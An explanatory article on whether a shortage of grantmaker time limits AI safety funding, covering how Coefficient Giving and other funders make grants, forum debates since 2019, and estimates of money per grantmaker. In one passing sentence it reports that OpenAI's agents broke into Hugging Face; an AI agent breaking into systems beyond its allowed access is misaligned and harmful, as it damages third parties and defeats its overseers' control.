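# Grantmaker staff capacity as a limit on AI safety funding

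## How AI safety grants are made and who makes them

AI safety grants fund people and organizations that try to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Most of the money comes from philanthropists and some from governments. It pays for technical research, work on law and policy, and courses and fellowships that bring new people into the field. Grantmakers find, investigate and recommend grants on a funder's behalf. A funder's staff capacity is the number of hours that its grantmakers and their managers have for this work.

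An AI safety funder can have money it wants to spend and still leave plausible proposals unread. Large funders have said since at least 2023 that they are in roughly this position. Someone has to read each proposal, find out whether the people behind it can do what they promise, and persuade whoever controls the money. People disagree about whether a shortage of staff time for this work limits spending.

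### From first contact to payment

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest AI safety funder. Its *Grantmaking Process* divides the path to a grant into five stages, though some teams regularly skip the first. Usually an investigator (the organization's word for the grantmaker who handles a grant) finds a group, talks to its leader and gets a rough idea of what a proposal might contain. If the investigator wants to go on, a manager or another senior colleague reads a short write-up and can stop the process before anyone asks the group for detailed plans.

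The investigation itself typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of work by the group seeking the grant. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Open Philanthropy earlier gave a wider range, from a week or less for grants that were small, urgent, or to a familiar organization, to nine months or more for large and complicated ones. The investigator asks what the group would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the group would use grants of different sizes.

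The grantmaker must also judge whether these four people can do what they propose. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists questions about applicants, including what their references look like and how strongly former colleagues endorse them, though Coefficient Giving's outline doesn't mention references. Answering these questions requires conversations and someone who knows how much weight to give a particular referee's praise. In a small field, that person may well know the applicants too, so Coefficient Giving requires each investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could create a conflict.

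The proposal may change before it is approved. An investigator can ask the group to expand one strand of work and shrink another, or make the second half of the money depend on a milestone. Sometimes the approvers want a narrower focus or want to fund another hire, and the investigator has to consult the group again before resubmitting the case. Some budget rules leave less room for judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* caps indirect costs (roughly, overheads) at 10% of direct costs for universities and typically 15% for other organizations.

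Once satisfied, the investigator writes a fuller recommendation for a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within one or two weeks. The approvers haven't investigated the case, so a good deal depends on how well the investigator anticipates their questions in the write-up. Certain senior staff also have a small pool of "discretionary" money with a much shorter approval process. Under an older rule at Open Philanthropy, up to 10% of a programme officer's grantmaking could go this way.

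After approval, a separate grants team collects the group's details, and Coefficient Giving formally recommends the grant to a body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures foundation or a large charity that manages donors' giving accounts. That body runs the legal checks. For an American charity, this can mean little more than confirming its status in the tax authority's database. Checks on a foreign nonprofit include screening its leaders against sanctions lists. They commonly take 45 to 90 days, unless the nonprofit already holds a certificate that it is equivalent to an American charity. In 2024, the median time from approval to payment ranged from 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits outside universities to 76 days for foreign universities. The delay matters to a group with salaries to pay, but over 99.5% of grants that reached conditional approval have gone on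 to receive funding.

After the funder pays a grant, the investigator often checks in every six months, by phone or with a form. A renewal (a further grant to an existing grantee) requires another investigation, which focuses on what the group has done since the last one and can be quicker. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the funder's animal welfare team aims to begin the renewal process at least three months before the grant closes, and asks for a new budget, a list of accomplishments and a list of goals. If the team decides against renewing, it often pays for one more year at the same annual level so that the grantee can adjust.

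The first conversation, the investigation, the write-up and the senior decision all need staff who know the field, and much of this work is repeated at renewal. The legal and payment steps need expertise too, but not knowledge of the field. It is harder to say how many hours the skilled work takes. *Grantmaking Process* gives a figure of 20 hours for the applicant but none for the investigator or the approvers, whose time matters most here.

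### Passive grantmaking, active grantmaking and renewals

The research group above was already at work when the funder learned of it. Grantmakers also spend time on projects that don't exist yet. The AI teams at Coefficient Giving fund incoming proposals, renewals and new organizations that their grantmakers help create.

In passive grantmaking, grantmakers evaluate proposals that applicants send in. Despite the name, they can reshape a proposal heavily before recommending it. For renewals, they start from a record of past work, and the main question is often whether a strong grantee could use much more money.

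In active grantmaking, a grantmaker identifies a gap in the field and helps start a project to fill it. For example, a grantmaker might notice that the field lacks a credible scorecard comparing AI companies on safety. The grantmaker then sketches the project, looks for a founder who could run it, persuades that person to try, and helps with the plan and the first budget, all before there is a proposal to investigate. Designing a new funding programme also counts as active grantmaking. Staff at Coefficient Giving think this work takes far more of their time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants does.

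An open call, or request for proposals, combines active and passive grantmaking. Someone first has to work out which research the funder wants and describe it well enough to attract the right people. The passive work starts when the proposals arrive.

People disagree about how actively funders should seek out projects. One argument for doing so is that important gaps stay open when funders wait for applications. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, a 2026 announcement, argues instead for keeping applications open to anyone. It argues that a funder who starts from a view of what should exist will do well with ideas someone already has in mind, but will miss projects that nobody thought to ask for.

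One grantmaker who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team guessed that a third of his time went to work outside grantmaking in the narrow sense, such as advising grantees on strategy, writing memos, hiring and training colleagues, and introducing people to one another. He allowed that others' experience might differ a lot. If his guess is close to typical, a full-time grantmaker spends well under a full working week investigating grants.

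### The main funders

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who chairs the organization. In late 2025, Forbes India put the assets of their foundation, Good Ventures, at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's own fortune at another $11 billion. It also reported that Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the couple's grants. The organization's new name reflects its wish to serve other donors too. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

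Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and temporary evaluators called recommenders judge the applications. SFF had twelve recommenders in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Each recommender states how much value further money would add to each application, and an algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating funds. SFF (2023) calls this procedure the S-Process. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, some of which concern climate change and animal welfare.

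The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, many of them to individuals and very young projects. It belonged to EA Funds, which *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* describes as a channel for individual donations. EA Funds has been part of the Centre for Effective Altruism since mid-2025. The managers who chose the LTFF's grants largely spent most of their working time on other things, by design. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they chose to step back in the summer of 2026, partly because they thought their other projects were more valuable. About $0.9 million of the remaining money will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and expects to make grants typically below $150,000.

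The other $2.8 million or so is for existing applicants and similar projects. Most of it will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders use the S-Process together and each chooses which evaluators to follow. *Lightcone Commons* tentatively lists $10 million from Tallinn for the first round, on condition that others match it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Some of Moskovitz's money may therefore reach AI safety projects without going through Coefficient Giving's process.

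Longview Philanthropy advises major donors, who have the final say over their own gifts, and runs pooled funds, for which its grantmakers choose the grants. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* is about one of these pooled funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview also has private funds and reports on them only to their donors, which leaves it freer to back confidential or high-variance projects.

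Manifund runs a website where donors can fund projects directly. In a regranting programme that began in 2023, it has also given chosen individuals, called regrantors, budgets to grant at their own discretion. Its co-founder Austin Chen also has a new incubator for software projects, Surplus, which he discusses in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

The OpenAI Foundation draws on its 26% stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion in March 2026 according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its chair, Bret Taylor, promised that it would spend at least $1 billion that year, though much of that is for health and other causes. The programme closest to AI safety is called AI resilience. It is led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and is one of the three initial priorities the foundation lists. In 2024, before this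 expansion, the foundation paid out about $7.6 million.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, bringing the project's total funding to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The institute oversees the selection, and OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects are chosen.

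### Four possible limits on spending

A proposal that looks good may go unfunded because the funder has more projects above its funding bar (the lowest expected value at which it will make a grant) than it can pay for. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* described a shift to this situation in 2023. For some years, grantmakers had been able to fund the projects they found promising and still have money left over. Then, within a month or two, the author was hearing of a round with far more applications than it could fund. The author said this evidence was mostly word of mouth.

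Grantmaking can also be held up when money is available but nobody is free to investigate grants. In that case, a funder needs another competent grantmaker rather than more money. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* argues that "evaluator hours" are not the largest obstacle to spending billions well, and that the field has a greater need for the ability to notice and act on important ideas that others underrate. If that's right, a funder could double its staff and still struggle to spend well, because the new people would help it get through applications faster but would overlook the same ideas.

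In a shortage of fundable projects, grantmakers have both money and time but find too few projects above their bar. According to its announcement, the Transformative AI Fund expects roughly this in the coming years, because there are too few organizations that can use the money to hire people and run projects, and good founders are hard to find. The size of the shortage depends on the bar, though, since lowering it would make some existing projects fundable.

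A donor's preferences can also rule out a project that the grantmaker rates highly. Tallinn, for example, gives SFF guidance on his philanthropic priorities for each round. A host institution's limits can have a similar effect. LTFF grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The person who wrote the closing announcement began to choose which grants to consider based on what the centre could handle.

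Shortages of grantmakers, fundable projects and money are hard to tell apart from the outside. Any of them could explain why an applicant gets a rejection without reasons or hears nothing for months. One shortage can also cause another. A grantmaker who spends half a year recruiting a founder has turned staff time into a fundable project, so too few grantmakers can look like too few projects. A donor may also hold money back until there is someone trustworthy to spend it, and then too few grantmakers will look like too little money to everyone waiting for a grant.

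## What funders have said about their own staffing

Well before AI safety funding reached its present size, people were complaining that grantmakers had too little time to check promising proposals. On 9 March 2019, someone using the pen name EA person published *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. Agarwalla (2020), in *Collection of constraints in EA*, credits the post to Toon Alfrink. The post is about effective altruism (EA) as a whole, of which AI safety is one cause among several.

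### The 2019 vetting debate

Alfrink was puzzled that the movement had billions of dollars while plenty of capable people couldn't find jobs in it. He estimated that 10 to 20 young organizations would gladly have used the money to hire those people, and he knew at least five of the founders. Grantmakers might have looked at the new organizations and decided they weren't good enough. Or they might have had too few staff to find out in time, and so made the safer choice to hold off or fund someone more established. Alfrink thought the truth was probably a mixture, and his impression was that standards were too high.

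Alfrink's evidence was mostly anecdotal. One grantmaker interviewed a startup, rejected it, and explained when pressed that it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and so relied more on references. Another startup approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised an answer in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and admitted at one point that it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly. The startup was still waiting when Alfrink wrote. The delay looks like a shortage of staff time, but the rejection looks more like a shortage of expertise, which even a funder with plenty of generalists could have.

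It is also hard to distinguish a shortage of staff from high standards. Another forum user pointed out that the amount of vetting a funder needs grows with its standards, from none if it would accept anything to an endless amount if its bar is so high that nothing satisfies it. So a grantmaker who complains of too few colleagues and an applicant who complains of too high a bar may be describing the same backlog of applications.

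Alfrink explained in the comments that he used a pen name because he didn't want to endanger projects he was associated with by criticizing people who might fund them. Other applicants probably have the same worry, in which case the public hears about delays mainly from the funders.

Claire Zabel, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that "vetting" was roughly, but not exactly, the problem. She and her colleagues had already made some of the easier grants, and each further grant took more effort. Sometimes the case was confusing or nobody knew the people. Some teams were inexperienced and needed advice. Other projects were aimed at the wrong thing, and the two sides had to talk until one changed its mind. Often there was only a person with a vague idea and no team. If Zabel was right, a funder that works down its list of opportunities needs more staff time for each successive grant,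 and may have to hire just to maintain its spending. She suspected that lowering the bar for grants would be bad for the world, though she didn't explain why, and she wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

Denise Melchin, by contrast, had time to vet more applications than she received. She managed grants at the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement itself. The fund had just held its first open application round and received far fewer applications than she expected. It funded perhaps a quarter of them. About half were so clearly below the bar that she didn't investigate them further. The rest seemed borderline, and where she did investigate, the results confirmed her first impression. She thought the fund lacked mentoring and outreach to possible founders. A year later she reported that nothing had changed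 and that the fund was still getting about 12 applications per cycle.

Melchin's reply is the best evidence in the thread against a staff shortage, because she had spare hours and found that using some of them made no difference to her decisions. But she was describing one fund in a field where few people were starting projects, and she said other fields were different.

Jan Kulveit, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with good judgement and knowledge of the field. A grantmaker who gets a proposal from an ambitious AI alignment startup often can't judge it and has to ask an expert. If the proposal is complex enough, junior experts also hesitate to endorse it, so it goes to the few people who have final authority, and they have much other work to do. Kulveit concluded that adding staff at funders would help, but less than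 one would expect.

Later that month, Kulveit (2019), in *Request for comments*, proposed a way to use less of the experts' time. Two volunteers would spend two to five hours each on a project, one writing up its possible problems and the other its benefits. Forum readers would comment for about a week, and a panel would then spend 90 minutes rating the proposal. Senior people would be involved only if the panel disagreed. Oliver Habryka, who had seen a draft, doubted that the work could be divided this way. He had spent 15 minutes trying to list only the negative consequences of a project and failed, because most of them were tied to the benefits. Under Alfrink's post, another commenter questioned whether experts mattered so much, arguing that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in what they fund and rely heavily on the strength of the founding team.

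Forum users later disagreed about what the three replies showed. One took all three as evidence that vetting wasn't much of a constraint. Another answered that only Melchin had said so, which seems the better reading. Zabel and Kulveit both thought people were scarce, but they meant people who were more experienced and harder to hire than the vetters Alfrink wanted more of.

### One person for technical research

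Open Philanthropy had known for years that it would need staff to give away its donors' money. Karnofsky (2015), in *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?*, explained that the organization hadn't tried hard to recommend more giving because it preferred to build capacity. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes growing the team to give away billions of dollars well as one of the main tasks of the organization's first decade.

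Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote in September 2023 that she was the only person there who focused mainly on funding technical AI safety research. Her team had no other members, though one person was due to join in October. She was responding to talk that money for AI safety had become very tight, and she wanted people to know that Open Philanthropy was aiming to spend more. But she said its three AI teams (hers, Luke Muehlhauser's on governance and Claire Zabel's on bringing people into the field) were all "quite understaffed" and couldn't evaluate all the plausible AI-related proposals between them.

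Cotra says she began making grants in November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX left many of its grantees without money they had been counting on. For the first few months she worked full-time on applicants affected by the collapse, largely academics. After that, she spent much of her time maintaining and renewing existing grants and evaluating opportunities that Open Philanthropy's advisers referred to her. She wanted to use the rest for strategy, hiring, and encouraging researchers to work on the directions she thought most important. She held off on open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

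Cotra was also slow to fund new research organizations. In Open Philanthropy's experience, these grants often led to complications that didn't arise with academic grants, especially if the founders were young, so it set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to study or change careers. Senior staff hadn't had enough time to settle on a policy for such grants, so she had to think through every case from scratch, which took up more of her limited time.

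Her account also suggests that capable strangers who wanted to start research organizations were likely to lose out. They had no open call to apply to, faced the higher bar, and needed the most time-consuming kind of investigation. Existing grantees were already on her list, and people an adviser knew could get onto it. Cotra didn't claim that she had turned down better projects as a result, but she knew that the way she had arranged her work would miss many capable strangers if they existed.

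Cotra was planning a wider hiring round when she wrote this, and she soon published an appeal for recruits, *New roles on my team* (2023). In it, she wrote that technical safety giving was "far away from where it should be" and had considerable room to grow. Readers may discount that claim because she was trying to fill the jobs. Her account of how she spent her time is more credible, since an applicant would soon have noticed if she had been running open calls or had a team.

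In a 2023 discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally and not to fill a job, described many colleagues as extremely short of capacity. For that reason, the grantmaker wouldn't conclude that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. The grantmaker also estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's better-rated applicants had applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes as well.

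In the same discussion, someone who worked on the LTFF's grants guessed that if most of its grantees went to Open Philanthropy instead, they would either wait many months for an answer or quickly hear that nobody had time and that they should try the LTFF. But the LTFF had very little staff capacity itself and took even longer to respond, so the writer favoured giving it only a modest amount of extra money. This deserves more trust than a plea for new colleagues, because the fund was appealing for donations at the time and the writer was arguing against its immediate interest.

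Peter Favaloro, who had earlier overseen Open Philanthropy's macroeconomic policy grants, was building a second technical safety team alongside Cotra's. A critic had complained on the forum that the organization had done surprisingly little for technical AI safety, with perhaps one full-time grantmaker. Favaloro went further than Cotra in admitting fault, agreeing that for the past year or two this work had been "too bottlenecked" by grantmaking capacity, which depended on Open Philanthropy's ability to hire technical grantmakers.

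He probably wrote this in the second half of 2024, because he still expected to publish an open call within a few months, and he, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau announced a $40 million call on 6 February 2025. He had also already hired some junior grantmakers, and Mendel joined the team around November 2024, going by what Mendel wrote a year later in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025).

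Favaloro added the caveat that when he and his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. This suits the funder because it partly excuses the low spending. But he was also planning to hire more grantmakers, and he had no obvious reason to tell potential applicants that there was little to fund. I think his observation is honest but incomplete.

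Cotra had been holding off on calls for proposals because of a lack of staff. A search for projects that are ready now will miss researchers who would have written a proposal if there had been a call.

### Founders or grantmakers

By late 2025, Coefficient Giving's staff were talking less about unread proposals and more about research that nobody had proposed. Mendel said he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals by describing the research he wanted to fund, pitching ideas to promising researchers, and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans.

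In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (1 December 2025), Luke Muehlhauser said he thought most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project devoted to them, including policy work in important countries that the field had neglected. He attributed this mainly to a lack of promising applications to Coefficient Giving and other funders for most of the work they wanted done.

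Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers when he published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* on 13 May 2026. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money depended on a tiny number of advisers. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the organization hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

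Muehlhauser's explanation makes the two appeals compatible, although one might suspect people of calling whatever they are asking for scarce. He acknowledged in May that founders were scarce too, but thought that grantmakers with more time would find more of them. Much of his team's success in starting projects had come from people outside its immediate networks. How good a use of grantmakers' time this is depends on how many hours it takes to find a founder and how often the resulting project works, and he gave no figures for either.

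The $30 million a new grantmaker might direct isn't all additional giving, because a colleague might have approved some of the same renewals. Muehlhauser also expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and active grantmaking, where money moves more slowly. A new hire could still direct $30 million if the new projects were large or the job included a few big renewals. For comparison, *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 70 full-time equivalents working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and $1 billion in expected grants for 2026, or about $14 million per full-time equivalent, though presumably not all of the 70 investigate grants.

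Muehlhauser gave more detail in the comments. The writer Scott Alexander asked why well-known organizations still had funding gaps if money was available. Muehlhauser replied that some were looking for other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. Some could do good with more money, but not enough to meet its standard for funding. Others had found new uses for money soon after their last grant, and his colleagues didn't have the capacity to investigate such claims every few months. Still others were waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody would have time to consider soon. Only the last two cases result from a shortage of staff. He didn't say how common each case was, so it's impossible to tell how much of the unspent money would be granted if Coefficient Giving hired another grantmaker.

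Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up when a candidate turned it down. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but it wouldn't hire people below its bar for the role, partly because managers' time was scarce too. So the shortage of grantmakers is partly a result of the funder's own hiring standards. Those standards may be right, since a bad grantmaker can waste both money and a manager's attention. But because the funder chose them, it is harder to attribute the unspent money entirely to circumstances outside its control.

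### What a departing grantmaker saw

Julian Hazell's account is more useful than Muehlhauser's because he described what happened to particular kinds of proposal. He had worked on the governance team for two and a half years and left a few weeks before publishing *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* on 30 March 2026. While there, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar rejected or delayed longer than they should have been, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Promising ideas for active grantmaking also regularly went without serious attention. Coefficient Giving had recently paused its open call on AI governance, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

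The word "plausibly" matters in Hazell's account, because nobody can know whether a proposal was above the bar without properly evaluating it. Favaloro's colleagues looked for missed opportunities and found fewer excellent ones than they expected, though in a different part of the field. Some of the proposals Hazell described would surely have failed a full investigation. His claim is still serious, because an applicant rejected for lack of staff time may have taken the rejection as a judgement on the idea.

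Hazell wasn't a neutral observer, since he wrote the post to persuade people to become grantmakers and was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation. People at his old employer had also commented on a draft. But when Alexander asked what was stopping funders from hiring more people, Hazell acknowledged that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly and might still be doing so. He said that experienced managers were scarce, and that funders were cautious about giving someone influence over large sums because a busy manager can't check a grantmaker's judgement as easily as a colleague can review a research paper before it goes out.

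Coefficient Giving has responded partly by changing how it works. In *More on Deferral*, another recruiting post from the governance team, Lawsen mentions big internal changes meant to make the organization faster and less bureaucratic as its grants against catastrophic risks grow to around $1 billion a year. A reader of Muehlhauser's post had asked why funders should hire more grantmakers when they could investigate less rigorously. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. If he is right, funders have some control over how many hours a grant requires, and a staff shortage can lead to less thorough vetting while funding continues.

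In July, Aaron Scher asked how a funder could tell if it didn't need more grantmakers, since nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity. He thought Coefficient Giving had a lot of money and too few obviously strong applicants. If so, more people to read applications won't help much, and the case for hiring depends on whether active grantmaking works. Scher expected active grantmaking to be very hard and hadn't seen evidence to justify confidence in it. Hazell's queue of proposals is a partial answer, since it suggests that some applications were worth reading. But Muehlhauser wanted most of his new staff time for strategy and active grantmaking, and the queue doesn't resolve Scher's doubt about the latter. Hazell conceded that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe.

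### Admissions, appeals and what changed

Favaloro, the LTFF writer and Hazell (on slow hiring) all made admissions that reflected badly on their own organizations or weakened their own case. Together with Cotra's account of her working year, these admissions make it hard to doubt that a lack of staff delayed some AI safety grants and prevented others. None of them estimated how much money was affected. The large dollar figures come from Muehlhauser's job advertisement, so the evidence for the size of the problem is weaker than the evidence that it exists.

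Cotra, Favaloro, Hazell and Muehlhauser were also all describing the same employer. Its staffing matters because it is the largest funder, but its habits may not be typical. People at the LTFF had reached a different view by the summer of 2026, when they said in the fund's closing announcement that evaluator hours were not the largest obstacle to spending billions well. Its managers knew that kind of shortage firsthand, because the fund had been desperately short of evaluator hours three years earlier.

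Between 2019 and 2026, the complaint came first from applicants and then from funders. Alfrink hid his name because he was criticizing people with money. By 2026, funders were making much the same criticism of themselves under their own names, and linking to job applications. The amount of money available had changed too. Kulveit wrote in 2019 that applications outnumbered the available budget slots, whereas Muehlhauser later worried that money would sit idle. Funders also now most wanted staff to help generate proposals rather than judge them, which Zabel had already described as part of the job.

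The shortage of experienced people hardly changed. The few busy experts Kulveit described, the senior staff who had no time to settle Cotra's policy on new organizations, and the managers who limited Muehlhauser's hiring are much the same kind of person. Advertising for junior grantmakers doesn't quickly get a funder more of these people, and each junior hire takes up some of their time.

Coefficient Giving could make much of this easier to judge, without naming applicants, by counting how many proposals it turned away or left waiting for lack of staff and how many it investigated and found below its funding bar. In May 2026, after reading Muehlhauser's explanation of the funding gaps, a forum user called Larks made a similar suggestion, that Coefficient Giving should tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to which applicant.

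## How many grantmakers there are and how hiring has gone

The funders who said they were short of staff didn't say how much money was waiting to be granted as a result. Dividing the amount funders give by the number of grantmakers gives a rough idea of each one's workload. But nobody keeps a register of grantmakers, and funders add up their giving in several ways.

### Money per grantmaker

Coefficient Giving made $46 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, the latter across more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Figures from late 2025 were slightly lower, at $40 million for 2024 and over $140 million for 2025. The letter attributes much of the growth to the 2025 open call, for which the organization changed how it approves grants. The technical team roughly tripled over about the same period, so it's hard to say how much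 of the growth came from the extra staff.

The totals are larger when they include security work and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The organization committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

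The number of grantmakers is much less certain. Hazell guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs.

The 1 November 2026 edition of *AI safety funder bulletin* covers 13 funders with a combined staff of 140, but many of these people don't make grants. At Coefficient Giving, 43 of the 75 staff counted are on AI-focused grant teams, and the other 32 represent a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff. The bulletin also leaves out some people who choose grants, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's part-time recommenders.

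The same 13 funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though this counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Hazell expected only that the total would pass $1 billion. The table shows how much money each person would direct under different combinations of these figures.

| People counted | At $1 billion a year | At $1.85 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (low end of Hazell's estimate) | $33 million | $62 million |
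| 60 (high end of Hazell's estimate) | $17 million | $31 million |
| 90 (Hazell, with leaders and advisers) | $11 million | $21 million |
| 140 (the bulletin, with support staff) | $7 million | $13 million |

Estimates of funding per grantmaker range from $7 million to $62 million, mostly because people disagree about who counts as a grantmaker. The amount of funding is also uncertain. An earlier 2026 edition of the bulletin forecast that Longview Philanthropy would direct $350 million that year, a figure its compiler got by doubling a half-year rise in the total on Longview's website. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

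A few very large grants can also change the average. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than Coefficient Giving's technical team gave to all grantees in 2025. Coefficient Giving also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Two grantmakers recommended each of those two grants. A year with several such grants makes grantmakers look very productive, although much of the money will go out in later years. By mid-October, the public lists for Coefficient Giving's two main funds in this area included only about $287 million in grants for 2026, because several of the biggest grants weren't on them yet.

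The comparison of growth rates depends less on who counts as a grantmaker. Hazell found from old records that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for all catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025, which is roughly 25% to 35% a year in both periods. The organization's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to almost triple in 2026. Even if his headcounts are somewhat off, money has grown far faster than staff.

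### The money that may follow

The OpenAI Foundation and the new shareholders of the AI company Anthropic could add far more money to AI safety than it now has. The amount is easy to exaggerate because reports of their wealth combine pledges, shares their owners can't yet sell, and grants already paid.

The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion goal counts grant agreements it has approved, including those it hasn't yet paid. The bulletin cites an Inside Philanthropy report that by late September 2026 the foundation had approved over $750 million in agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. AI resilience also covers AI's effects on young people and defences against biological and cyber attacks, so not all of that money is for AI safety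 in the usual sense.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, and another $26 billion from a private sale. That money belongs to the company, so any large increase in donations would come from its shareholders and a new charitable fund. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion, at the listing price. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, but many can't sell or give away most of them until spring 2027.

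| Money | Where it stood in autumn 2026 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, nearly $200 million | Paid out | All its programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation, over $130 million | Announced in June, recipients unpublished | AI resilience |
| Anthropic founders, $112 billion | Pledged | Causes the founders choose |
| Anthropic employees, $232 billion | Mostly locked until spring 2027 | Whatever the owners want |
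| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | Planned | Charitable purposes |

At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% of the company would be worth about $75 billion. All of the Anthropic figures will change with the share price.

The founders and employees may care more than most donors about AI safety, but charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for the money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes once both companies were public.

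If the founders spread their $112 billion over ten years and gave a tenth of it to AI safety, that would come to about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving now commits to AI. If each grantmaker directed $13 million to $31 million a year, the field would need about 35 to 85 more of them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* similarly predicts that just doubling 2026 giving would create demand for dozens of new grantmakers. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, where the author used to work, as the article discloses.

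These estimates assume each grantmaker will keep directing about the same amount of money. If grants keep getting bigger, the field will need fewer new people.

### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

The shortage of grantmakers looks severe when measured by the amount of money per grantmaker. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, compared the number of grantmakers with the number of people they fund, and the shortage looked much less severe to him.

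Commenting on Muehlhauser's appeal for recruits, Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety in May 2026, by extending the trend between published estimates for 2022 and 2025. He took the number of grantmakers, about 50, from Hazell's post, though he suspected there were more. That makes 28 workers per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work at AI companies or for governments and need no grants, so fewer than 28 depend on each grantmaker. If a typical organization has about ten staff, a figure he got from the chatbot Claude, 28 people amount to about three organizations. He thought a grantmaker could handle many more than three grants, particularly as renewals for well-known groups should need little review.

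A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low. Their more fundamental objection was that the right comparison was with the people who could work on AI safety if they had funding, because much of a grantmaker's work is bringing these people into the field. A count of people already there leaves them out. The grantmaker added that renewals could also take time, because grantmakers help organizations plan, hire and expand.

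Abramovitch accepted that bringing people into the field took longer, but was otherwise unconvinced by the reply. He argued that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves, so the ratio must be informative. He also argued that many people would say almost anyone could work on AI safety with enough funding, which would make the alternative ratio useless. He added that a shortage of things to fund might be a reason for grantmakers to leave and start projects.

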